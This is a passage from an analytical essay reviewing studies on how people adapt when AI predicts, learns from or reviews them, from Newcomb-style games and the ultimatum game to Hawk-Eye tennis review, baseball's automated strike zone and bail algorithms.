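The other group's behaviour is also roughly what ordinary learning would produce. People who took one box got $3 every time and had no bad outcome to discourage them, although a careful player could see that taking both boxes would have paid $4. To separate learning from the effect of being predicted, the researchers would need another group that also kept finding Box B empty but had no predictor. They didn't use a random device because they thought it couldn't express a constant expectation about someone's behaviour without deception.

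Average belief in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6% over the five rounds. But in the paper's regression, belief rose by about one point a round among people who kept seeing a prediction of two boxes and fell by about 1.3 points a round among the others.

Naito and Shirado emphasise that 30.6% was still twice the rate with a random generator, and present this as evidence that the AI's influence persists after five failed predictions in a row. This slightly overstates the case, because people had seen only four results when they made their fifth choice, and the AI had failed only when they took one box. Someone who took both boxes four times saw four correct predictions, and might have taken one box on the fifth choice out of curiosity. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people still trusted an AI that had always been wrong about them.

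### When people see the prediction

A person who sees the prediction is responding to it rather than only anticipating it, and she can comply, defy it or ignore it. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) expected defiance. Reactance, in psychology, is the discomfort people feel when something threatens their freedom, and it can drive them to do the opposite of what they think others want. The researchers mention a 1975 experiment in which people chose between card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. Those who believed the predictions were moderately or highly accurate went against them more often than those who believed their accuracy was low.

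Gorny and colleagues used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger who has no say. They trained a model on about 15,700 earlier decisions. It used facts such as age, income and religion to predict whether a person would give at most 25% of the money, between 25% and 50%, or more than 50%, and it was right 61.7% of the time. They then gave 754 people 200 points each, worth £2, and showed some of them a personal prediction such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points."

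Seeing the prediction didn't make people significantly more likely to depart from it. People who didn't see one ended up an average of 2.9 percentage points below their predicted range, and people who did ended up 4.3 points below, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who saw a prediction gave less, an average of 31.5% of the money compared with 35.8% for those who didn't.

It isn't clear why. Someone predicted to give 51 to 100 points can give 60 instead of 100 without proving the prediction wrong, so people may have taken the range as permission to be less generous. However, the predictions didn't measurably change what people thought others would give or what they considered appropriate. Reactance may explain part of the result. In an exploratory analysis, people with above-average reactance scores fell about 3.6 points further below their range when they saw the AI's prediction,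 while the others showed no significant change.

In a third group, a human who regularly used AI tools had decided whether participants would see their predictions. The human's approval did not detectably change the effect of a prediction. The participants who fell furthest below their range were those who heard that the human had found the tool unhelpful and withheld the prediction. They were 4.1 points lower than people in the ordinary no-prediction group, a difference that was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.025) but not in another (p = 0.112). They never saw the prediction, so they can't have been reacting to its content.

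Everyone in this experiment, including the people who saw no prediction, knew that an AI tool could predict decisions from answers like theirs. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of seeing a prediction and doesn't measure the effect of knowing that one exists. A researcher could isolate the effect of knowing by telling a random half of the participants that software had made a sealed prediction with no bearing on their pay. Naito and Shirado's game doesn't isolate that effect either, because its predictions affected pay.

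### When someone else has seen it too

Predictions about people usually go to someone who makes decisions about them, such as an employer or a lender. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) studies what happens when the person being scored also learns the score. In the experiment, an investor has 10 units of money and can keep them or pass them to a borrower, who then receives 30. The borrower can return any amount, including nothing. A model trained for the study predicts from survey answers whether a borrower will return more than 10, which would leave the investor better off.

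The experiment divided 566 borrowers into five groups. The first group heard nothing about predictions. Borrowers in the other four considered a prediction from either the model or human experts, and knew whether the investor had seen it. These borrowers said how much they would repay under a favourable prediction and under an unfavourable one, before learning which one they had received.

Repayments moved towards the model's prediction. Borrowers who weren't told the prediction repaid 12.15 units on average. Those told of a favourable prediction repaid 13.45 if the investor had also seen it and 13.22 if he hadn't. Those told of an unfavourable prediction repaid 9.13 if he had seen it and 10.45 if he hadn't. So an unfavourable prediction reduced repayments further when borrowers knew that the investor had seen it and invested anyway.

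Borrowers' beliefs about what the investor expected from them moved in the same direction. They thought he expected 12.56 units back when there was no prediction, but only 5.79 when he had invested despite an unfavourable one. Bauer and Gill suggest that the score serves as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. They also think it gives people an excuse, since a borrower can tell herself that an investor who ignored such a warning can't care much about being repaid. They acknowledge that their data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

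The effect came from incorrect predictions. Borrowers whose survey answers suggested that they normally return favours repaid 13.73 units without a prediction and 9.49 when the investor had seen an unfavourable one. Less reciprocal borrowers repaid 9.41 without a prediction and 12.46 with a favourable one. Correct predictions made no significant difference, perhaps because they matched what people would have done anyway. "Correct" is a rough label, since the survey question classified only 63.4% of the borrowers in the first group correctly. Asking everyone about both predictions may also have enlarged the effect by inviting people to give two different answers.

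Predictions from human experts had much the same influence as the model's in three of the four comparisons. The exception was when the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and overridden it. Borrowers then repaid 12.03 units if the prediction came from experts and 9.13 if it came from the model. Borrowers assumed that investors trusted experts more, so they may have taken it as a real kindness when an investor overrode the experts. In fact, investors thought experts and the model were about equally accurate.

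The model was 19.4% more accurate when borrowers and investors knew its predictions than when borrowers didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its performance rose more modestly, from 0.567 to 0.603. Something similar could happen if a manager hires someone despite a low score and lets her find out about it. If she then makes less effort, his records will make it look as if the software was right and he shouldn't have overruled it.

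## Do people who adapt to an AI come to think in its terms?

People clearly change what they do while they think an AI is assessing them or learning from them. In one series of experiments, the change was still present a few days after the AI was removed. There is much less evidence that people come to share the AI's standards and apply them where no AI is involved. Writers often treat these three claims as one, partly because all of them could be true of the same person.

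The applicant who told the insurance company about her spreadsheet may have done so only because she expected software to score her answer. If she tells the same story out of routine at her next interview, with a human manager, she has internalised the adaptation. If she now thinks that calming a frightened customer isn't much of an achievement, she has gone further and adopted what she took to be the software's standard, which she might apply when she later hires people herself.

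Goergen and colleagues' randomised experiments show that people behave differently when they expect a machine to assess them. To show that the change persists, a researcher has to make sure people believe the machine is no longer assessing them, and compare them with people who never expected it to. Behaviour alone can't show that someone has adopted a standard, because people can follow standards they reject. The researcher could ask the applicant to judge two stories by a stranger, with nothing at stake for her, and see whether her judgment has changed. The study would also need a comparison group who had heard just as many spreadsheet stories without expecting software to score them, since people pick up standards from their surroundings.

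### Teaching an AI to be fair

The best evidence of persistence comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. Participants received offers from an AI and from other people, and the researchers told some of them their choices would train an AI to make offers. These participants rejected unfair offers more often than the others did, and kept doing so in a later session even though the researchers had told them their choices would no longer train anything. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change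 their own behavior when training AI*, and the sessions were two or three days apart, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

The same researchers had described two such experiments in more detail a year earlier, but without the results of the second session. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers each, in about six minutes. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session, and reminded them with a picture of a webcam. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The training group rejected more offers of $3 or less, and the published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations.

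The second experiment tested whether people training the AI rejected unfair offers to get better offers for themselves later. The researchers told 107 people that only others would face the AI they trained. These people rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 who expected to face it themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the 101 people who heard nothing about training, by about 0.69 and 0.62 standard deviations.

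Rejecting an offer cost very little. The bonus was 5% of what a player earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round came up, and less than a cent on average. WashU's statement that fairness cost players "a few bucks" is therefore an exaggeration, at least for these two experiments. The researchers note that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake.

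People who train an AI may not think far ahead. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants train an AI to accept or reject offers. Participants who would later make offers to this AI stood to gain by accepting low ones, because they would earn money now and might teach the AI to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

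Mentioning AI training does not always change people's choices. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), people could choose whether to train an AI. Most agreed without reading how the AI would use their choices, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers, but they may have cared more about fairness to begin with.

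### Why the change lasted

Treiman and colleagues interpret the persistence as habit. That is possible, but five or six minutes is a very short time to form a habit. Participants may instead have remembered rejecting low offers and wanted to be consistent, or decided that they were the kind of people who don't put up with them. They may also have doubted that the training had stopped. Feeling watched is a less likely explanation for the original change in behavior because, according to GovTech, the change still occurred when the researchers removed the webcam picture.

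Another possibility is that participants changed their minds about fairness. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* measured how people responded to unequal offers before and after they learned someone else's preferences, and found that this learning can teach a dislike of inequality. Spending a few minutes deciding what an AI should learn about splitting money might also make people stricter about the splits they accept.

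A habit of rejecting low offers should mostly be limited to the game where it formed and similar ones, whereas a stricter view of fairness should also affect how someone judges a split between two strangers. All five experiments used the ultimatum game, so they can't show which explanation is right. The researchers also didn't ask participants about their motives, so those remain unclear.

There is reasonable evidence that adaptation to an AI can persist for a few days when it no longer serves a purpose. But even if participants did change their standards, they couldn't have adopted the AI's, because the AI in these experiments had no standard of fairness to copy. Participants instead applied their own standard more strictly.

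### Taking on a measure

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can come to adopt a measure. People whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing, enter a setting that offers them a simplified version of those values, usually a number. Value capture occurs when the simplified version takes over their reasoning. For example, someone who buys a step counter to become healthier may end up caring about steps, and walk on an injured ankle to reach her daily total.

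Nguyen's main objection would apply even to an accurate number. Institutions design measures to be easy to collect and to work for many people, so someone who adopts one stops adjusting her values to her own life. Whether she could still make such a value her own is a separate question about autonomy. The argument is philosophical and uses examples to explain what value capture is and why it would be bad, but it doesn't establish how many people with step counters have stopped caring about their health.

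One of Nguyen's examples comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* changed American law schools by ranking them. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high admission-test scores, which counted in the ranking. Some placed applicants with lower scores in part-time programmes that the ranking excluded, and some gave their own graduates temporary jobs to improve their employment figures.

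This is strong evidence that people reorganise their work around a measure before it is next applied to them, but weaker evidence that they believe in it. Many administrators thought the rankings measured quality badly but tried to rise in them anyway, because applicants, alumni and employers took them seriously. A dean who despises the ranking but moves money to improve her school's place in it is adapting to the measure without thinking in its terms.

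Espeland and Sauder also argue that the rankings changed how people saw law schools. A single scale makes tiny differences between schools look important and hides differences it doesn't measure, such as a school's commitment to training lawyers for its own region. Seeing schools this way is closer to adopting a measure, and seems most likely among applicants who have never known law schools without rankings. But we can't tell from interviews how much of an applicant's respect for a high-ranked school is real belief and how much is a sensible guess that employers will respect it.

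The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for a process in which experts classify people, those people change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. One of his examples is multiple personality disorder, which a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. In *Making Up People* (2006), he writes that patients at first had two or three personalities, and that within a decade the average was 17. The new symptoms then became part of what psychiatrists expected to find.

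Some of these patients seem to have understood their own lives through the category, which goes well beyond performing for a doctor. Hacking's history shows that the diagnosis and the symptoms changed together, but we can't tell from it how much of the change was in the patients and how much was in what their therapists suggested or recorded.

Looping also requires people to learn how they have been classified. A psychiatric patient hears her diagnosis, and a law school can look up its rank. Our job applicant never sees her score, so she could adopt only the category she imagined. If she comes to value analysis over intuition after years of such interviews, she will have internalised her own lay belief about the software, which may be false. It would then be misleading to say she thinks in the machine's terms, because the terms came from her.

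In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger make the broadest claim of this kind, arguing that technical environments train people to behave like simple machines. A standard example is the "I agree" button under a website's terms. Users can't negotiate the terms, and reading them all would take far too long, so it is sensible to click at once. After thousands of websites, people click almost automatically. The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a human. Frischmann and Selinger propose a reverse test, which checks whether humans in a particular environment behave any differently from a machine.

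The example does show that a design can make it reasonable to respond without thinking. Frischmann and Selinger argue that many such designs together wear down people's capacity to think for themselves, but they don't measure this effect. Someone who clicks automatically may still be outraged when a friend tells her what she agreed to, so clicking is better evidence of routine than of any change in what people value.

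### Words from chatbots

Some words that chatbots favour have become more common in human speech. Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed hundreds of thousands of podcast episodes and academic YouTube talks and found an abrupt rise in words such as "delve" and "meticulous" after the release of ChatGPT. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted podcasts about science and technology, but no consistent change in a set of their synonyms.

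The unscripted podcasts are better evidence than the talks, because someone giving a talk may be reading text that a chatbot wrote. Even so, the rise in these words probably has little to do with people anticipating how an AI will respond. People pick up words from what they read and from each other, and a podcast guest who says "delve" has no reason to expect better results from software for saying it. Some of the words may also have been spreading for other reasons.

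When people do think about how a word will be received, they may avoid it. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" became much rarer in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after commentators identified it in early 2024 as a word ChatGPT uses often. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses often but which attracts less suspicion, continued to become more common. Researchers may have removed "delve" themselves or asked their chatbots to, but either way they seem to have moved away from ChatGPT's style because of the word's reputation.

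An experiment with students is sometimes read as evidence that AI changes how people write even after they stop using it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 210 undergraduates to learn about a topic and write an essay, and let a random group use AI. About a week later, 204 of the students returned and wrote a second essay without AI. According to the paper's introduction, the changes in writing "partially persisted".

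The detailed results are weaker. In the second session, students who had been allowed to use AI wrote essays that were 0.19 standard deviations longer and 0.05 easier to read than the control group's, but neither difference was statistically significant. Their vocabulary was 0.19 standard deviations less varied, which was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10). It had been slightly more varied than the control group's in the first session, so the later difference was not an earlier change that persisted. In the first session, a commercial AI detector flagged 9.4 percentage points more of their text than of the control group's, but that gap had disappeared by the second.

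Contractor and Reyes varied whether students could use a chatbot but not what they expected a machine to do with their essays. Even if the changes had clearly lasted, they would therefore be an effect of using AI rather than of anticipating its responses. About 69% of the students allowed to use AI did so, more often to get concepts explained than to draft text. Human graders gave this group's second essays slightly higher marks for clarity and use of evidence (both p < 0.10), so some of these students may just have learned to write better.

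### Learning a model's categories

The nearest thing to a person adopting a machine's categories may come from SickKids, a Canadian hospital. Its *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner who assesses children with hydronephrosis, in which a urinary tract blockage can obstruct a kidney. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted the severity of each case from ultrasound images. The model was in a silent trial, so its predictions were not used in the children's care. Over time, Rickard found she could anticipate how the model would classify an image. During a three-year period, the share of these children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

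The research team calls this "induced belief revision" and attributes it to her repeated exposure to the model. This is a single case with no comparison group, and three more years of reading ultrasounds might have improved her judgment without the model. She learned to anticipate the model's outputs, but nothing suggests that she changed her decisions just to agree with it. Because the trial was silent, she had nothing to gain from doing so.

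Experiments show that people can pick up a model's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, in which people sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a biased AI. The criteria were clear, and people could do the task well alone. Yet those who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after the help ended. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased in several kinds of task.

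These experiments are the best evidence that people take on a machine's way of sorting things. But participants in all of them saw the machine's answers, so they could have learned from those answers as they might from a textbook or a colleague. The applicant with her spreadsheet had no answers to learn from. To show that the findings extend to cases like hers, a researcher would have to find similar lasting changes in people who had only guessed how a machine would respond.

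### Playing along knowingly

Many people who adapt to a machine know that what they show it differs from what they think. The listeners in Cen and colleagues' study who kept separate accounts or hid their tastes had to know what those tastes were. Treiman herself swipes past some videos so that her social media feed shows her fewer like them, according to the article in GovTech. The child who replaced "devoid" with "without" to satisfy an AI checker did not need to believe that "without" was the better word, and law schools that gave their graduates temporary jobs knew what the jobs were for.

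Awareness may also offer some protection. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduces how much of an AI's bias people acquire. The decline of "delve" after it became notorious is consistent with this, although writers who avoided the word were guarding against their readers' suspicions rather than a machine's mistakes.

This counts against the claim that people who adapt to a machine generally adopt its standards, but it doesn't show that they never do. Someone who has fully adopted a standard no longer notices a gap between it and her own view, so she won't say in a survey that she is playing along. Deliberate gaming could also turn into belief if a person repeats a story about herself for so many years that she forgets why she chose it.

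Finding such people would require a record of what they thought beforehand. A researcher could ask job seekers who have never used interview software which of two stories makes a better answer. The researcher would then randomly assign some of them to months of practice interviews with software and others to practice with a person, without giving either group scores or feedback. Afterwards, both groups would judge the same stories again on behalf of a friend whom only a human will interview. If the software group had moved further towards the spreadsheet story, they would have adopted a standard they had never seen any software apply.

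## Do human officials judge differently when a machine can overrule them?

Once players could ask a camera system to overturn a line call, tennis umpires began calling more of the closest balls in. They wrongly called fewer balls out, but wrongly called more balls in. Under this kind of automated review, the official decides first and can only guess whether the machine will overturn the call. The job applicants and caption writers in earlier experiments were guessing too, but they were trying to win something for themselves. An umpire decides for other people, so if the prospect of review changes her calls, it affects the players.

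Sport offers unusually clear evidence because each call has a correct answer that can be measured. In tennis, the Hawk-Eye camera system tracks whether a ball landed in or out, with an average error of 3.6 mm for a ball 67 mm wide. By contrast, a judge who detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Hawk-Eye also recorded matches for broadcasters before it could overrule umpires, so researchers can compare umpires' calls before and after that change.

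### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Professional men's tennis introduced Hawk-Eye review in March 2006. Players got two or three challenges per set and lost a challenge only when they were wrong. A big screen showed the result to the whole stadium. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's singles matches from before review with 589 from after it. Because a successful challenge changes the outcome, the researchers couldn't tell from the tracking data alone what an umpire had originally called, so they matched the data with records of the challenges. They assessed each crew of umpires as a whole.

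Before review was introduced, umpires got 13.9% of calls wrong when the ball bounced within 100 mm of the line. Afterwards the rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%. This is the study's best-known result but not its strongest, because the fall is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the features of each point.

The change in the type of mistake is much clearer. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, mistakes rose by about 8.5 points, or 34%. For balls landing just inside it, they fell by 4.1 points in the nearest 20 mm and 7.7 points in the next 20. Among all balls within 20 mm of the line, the share that umpires called in rose from 42.8% to 49%. (The paper calls this a 12.6% increase, but measured against the earlier rate it is 14.5%.)

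The rules of tennis may explain why umpires leaned this way. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and a player challenges, the challenger wins the point. If she wrongly calls it out, play has already stopped, so she has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, and either choice may infuriate someone. Umpires had always made this second mistake, but players couldn't prove it on a big screen until 2006.

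### What being overruled costs

Almog and colleagues put a number on this with a model of an umpire who dislikes both mental effort and mistakes. A correct call is worth 1 to her, and a mistake that nobody challenges is worth 0. A mistake that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth 1 + c, where c is her penalty for being caught. If c is 0, she is simply glad that the right outcome stood. If c is −1, embarrassment cancels the gladness, and if it is lower still, she would rather have got away with the mistake. If players challenge a share η of wrong calls, a wrong call is worth, on average,

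η × (1 + c).

She can also see more accurately by paying closer attention, which takes more effort the more information she gains. The researchers estimated this effort from matches played before review was introduced. In those matches, 84.9% of the balls that umpires called in were in, and 87.6% of those they called out were out. The further these figures fall below 100%, the more effort attention must take. The researchers then assumed that a ball was as hard to see after 2006 as before, so they attributed any change in the calls to c.

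The estimate of c for wrongly calling a ball in was −0.903, which is statistically indistinguishable from −1, so umpires minded being overturned about as much as making the same mistake unnoticed. For wrongly calling a ball out, c was −1.374. The gap between a correct call and this mistake had grown from 1 to 1.374, which is the basis for the paper's claim that umpires cared 37% more about wrongly stopping play.

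That 37% applies only to mistakes that Hawk-Eye overturned, though, and players challenged just 44.9% of wrong "out" calls. An umpire making a call doesn't know whether a challenge will follow, so she has to weigh the average:

loss from wrongly calling out = 0.449 × 1.374 + 0.551 × 1 ≈ 1.17

loss from wrongly calling in = 0.415 × 0.903 + 0.585 × 1 ≈ 0.96.

In the model, then, her concern about this kind of mistake in general rose by about 17%. If she thinks the ball was in with probability p, she should call it in when p × 1.17 is greater than (1 − p) × 0.96, or when p is above 0.45. Before review, the threshold was 0.5. So if she sees a ball and thinks there is a 47% chance it was in, she now calls it in, whereas before review she would have seen the same thing and called it out.

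I would not rely on the paper's exact figures for the cost of attention. Its formula, applied to its published probabilities, gives 0.52 for balls that are in and 0.57 for balls that are out, but the paper reports 0.58 and 0.51.

The model also can't show that embarrassment caused the change, because it assigns every change in the calls to c. Umpires may instead have learned from the screen. Before review, they called only 42.8% of the closest balls in, when about 52% were in, and in perception experiments people see a moving object as further along its path than it is. The shift took more than a year to develop fully, which fits learning at least as well as fear of embarrassment. But learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because umpires who had learned to correct a bias should have made fewer mistakes, and their error rate on serves landing within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3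 percentage points.

Some other explanations are less plausible. A leading tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in and that the pool of umpires had stayed stable. The tour didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires in those years, and television viewers could already see its output before review began. The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of tournaments that continued without review, so another change after 2006 could have contributed.

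### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball (MLB) adopted the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) in 2026 to review umpires' calls. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026), only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and a team loses the right to do so after two unsuccessful challenges. ABS makes the final ruling on each challenge.

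Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 a game, and 54% succeeded, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Batters made 4,765 of the challenges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026), leaving 5,792 by catchers and pitchers. Players challenge only a small share of calls and pick the ones they doubt, so the 54% is not the umpires' overall error rate.

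Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to August 2026. They wanted to separate where umpires draw the edge of the zone from how consistently they apply it. In simplified form, their model is

chance of a strike call = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ)),

where d is how many inches inside the edge the pitch passed, α is how far outside the edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and σ is how gradually calls change from ball to strike around that boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α and σ are both 1 inch. A pitch one inch outside the zone then has a 50% chance of being a called strike. If α falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 38%, although the umpire is no better at telling pitches apart. If σ falls, he has become more consistent.

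Umpires' calls had been changing for years, so Lee and colleagues projected the 2015–2025 trend to 2026 and compared the projection with that year's calls. The boundary of the strike zone that umpires called had moved inward by more than the trend predicted, except at the top. Umpires were about as consistent as the trend predicted. Among four-seam fastballs near the edge of the zone, they called strikes on 25.0% of those that missed it, down from an average of 41.9% in earlier years. They still called balls on about 15% of those that hit it.

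### A new strike zone in the same season

Walks rose sharply in the first month of the season, after MLB had introduced the automated ball-strike system (ABS) and redefined the strike zone for it. The Arizona catcher James McCann was sure ABS was responsible, asking "What other rules have changed?" in NBC Sports' *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone*. But an umpire who followed the new definition would also have changed which pitches he called strikes, even if no machine could overrule him.

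The old zone was a three-dimensional space above home plate that ran from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his trousers. The new one is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of his height. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) estimated that the zone that umpires actually call for a six-foot batter shrank from about 454 to 439 square inches. Undoing the successful challenges barely changed the result, so the shrinkage came from the umpires' own calls.

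MLB had expected a smaller reduction, from 449 to 443 square inches. But its figures were for one particular count of balls and strikes, and the FanGraphs figures were for all counts, so the difference can't safely be attributed to umpires' fear of being overruled. FanGraphs also found that the zone had moved down, which may partly reflect a change in measurement. Until 2025 the tracking data gave a pitch's height at the front of the plate, and since 2026 they have given it at the middle, by which point most pitches have dropped a little. Lee and colleagues corrected for this, but the FanGraphs article doesn't mention a correction.

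Lee and colleagues adjusted for the difference between the old and new definitions, but every umpire got the new zone and the new system at the same time. They accept that either or both could explain the shift and don't claim that review caused it. *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from the umpire-grading site Umpire Scorecards, treats the challenge system itself as a redefinition of a strike. It points to another change, since the new system seems to allow umpires no margin of error.

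The timing is also inconclusive. FanSided (2026) reports that called strikes just off the zone fell from 2.1% of pitches in 2024 to 1.6% in 2025, when ABS was coming but could not yet overrule umpires in regular-season games. It concludes that the prospect of ABS was already deterring umpires from making these calls. But FanGraphs notes that changes in how MLB evaluates umpires have also moved the called zone in recent years.

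Players' behaviour offers a better clue. When a call was wrong by between one and three inches, batters challenged it roughly 19% to 30% of the time, while catchers and pitchers did so 31% to 65% of the time. Batters contest strikes and the fielding side contests balls, so an umpire who was unsure about a pitch and wanted only to avoid being overturned should have called a strike. Umpires instead called fewer strikes. Moving inward could still have reduced the number of overturned calls, because their zone had been too wide, but baseball shows no general swap of one mistake for another like the one in tennis. (Changeups, a slower type of pitch, are an exception, since umpires wrongly called more of them balls.)

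Umpires' treatment of star players also suggests that accountability played a part. Before 2026, batters with many All-Star selections tended to get a smaller strike zone than other batters, which helped them. That gap narrowed in 2026. Basing the zone on height does not obviously explain the change, whereas umpires who expect the stadium to see their mistakes have a reason to stop favouring stars. But a clearer definition may also leave less room for favouritism, even without a machine to enforce it.

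Minor-league baseball came closer to separating the effect of a new definition from the effect of letting a machine enforce it. In 2026 two leagues defined a swing by whether the bat had turned more than 45 degrees, but only one let batters appeal to the machine. KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026) reports that the share of swings that missed the ball fell from 25.3% to 24.1% in the league with appeals and from 23% to 22.9% in the other. Appeals overturned only about one call every seven games, too few to directly cause much of the drop in the league that allowed them. Umpires may have changed their calls because they anticipated appeals, but the leagues weren't assigned at random, and batters may also have swung differently.

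Umpires' reactions to being overturned are easier to observe. Within the same game, after ABS changed a ball to a strike, umpires widened their strike zone at the edge where they had been corrected. After ABS changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to narrow it, though that result could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues found no sign of either adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small one.

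### Decisions that nobody can check

A judge setting bail may have an algorithm's recommendation in front of her and expect to answer for ignoring it, though the algorithm usually can't overturn her decision. Her mistaken releases are also more visible than her mistaken detentions, because the public will hear about it if someone she releases commits a violent crime, but nobody can prove that someone she detained would have caused no trouble.

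Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge thinks a defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending and regards a bad release and a needless detention as equally serious. She will release him, because his risk is below her threshold of one half. Now suppose an algorithm recommends detention, and she expects twice the blame if she releases him anyway and he reoffends. She will detain anyone whose risk is above one third, including him, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed. If the algorithm instead recommends release and this halves the blame, she will release anyone whose risk is below two thirds.

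*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright, uses a natural experiment in bail courts to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk prediction behind it. According to Almog and colleagues, Albright found that recommendations influenced judges by making lenient decisions less risky for them personally. If a released defendant reoffends, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

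In Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024), David Almog imagined the opposite effect: judges might release fewer people if an algorithm could overturn their decisions to release. His example is hypothetical, but it is compatible with Albright's finding, because in both cases judges would move towards the decision that had become easier to defend.

Child-protection workers face a similar imbalance, because a child being harmed at home is more likely to cause a scandal than a needless investigation is. In a field experiment, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave some of these workers an algorithm's risk score for each case. Fewer children were hospitalized when workers had the score. According to Almog and colleagues' summary, workers shifted their attention to different features of the allegations, and the improvement didn't seem to come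 from following the score. The experiment shows that people can benefit from a score without deferring to it, but because the score was only advice, it doesn't show what these workers would do if a machine could overrule them.

Other officials have been less independent. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that police have followed incorrect algorithmic advice that they were free to reject, though it also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that staff changed the category in fewer than 1% of cases. Suggested reasons included lack of time, trust in the software's objectivity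 and fear of trouble with supervisors, but the low rate doesn't show which mattered most.

### Changing the inputs

An official who disagrees with a score can sometimes change the inputs instead of overriding the result. Suppose a benefits officer thinks a family needs help, but the software gives it 58 points and the cut-off is 60. She could override the score and write a justification that her supervisor may reject. Or she could change the family's answer about support from relatives from "some" to "none", which adds three points and leaves no record that she disagreed with the software.

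This is like the gaming in strategic classification, except that the person changing the features is the one who is supposed to report them. Counting overrides will not reveal it, but the distribution of scores may. If staff nudge cases over a cut-off, unusually many scores will fall just on the favourable side and unusually few just short of it.

Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found this pattern in Colombia, in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011). The government used a household survey to calculate a poverty score that determined who could receive welfare. A sharp break in the distribution of scores appeared at the eligibility threshold around the time local officials learned the formula. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some officials were buying votes rather than helping deserving families whom the formula wrongly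 excluded.

The Colombian score was a simple published formula. Officials would find it harder to work out which answer to change in a complicated model, but they could still learn by trial and error if the software let them enter a case several times. Their motive also matters. An officer who corrects a misleading answer is using knowledge that the software lacks, while one who invents an answer is undermining the software, though the records may be identical in both cases.

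### When expecting correction helps

Review seems most likely to improve judgment when officials could be paying closer attention. During a rally, a line umpire doesn't know when a ball will land near her line, and her mind can wander. The mistake rate on these shots fell by 2.3 percentage points, or 17%, after Hawk-Eye review began. On serves, she already knows when and roughly where to look, and the mistake rate for serves landing within 100 mm of the line hardly changed. If she is already seeing as well as she can, the prospect of review can change only how she makes calls when she is unsure.

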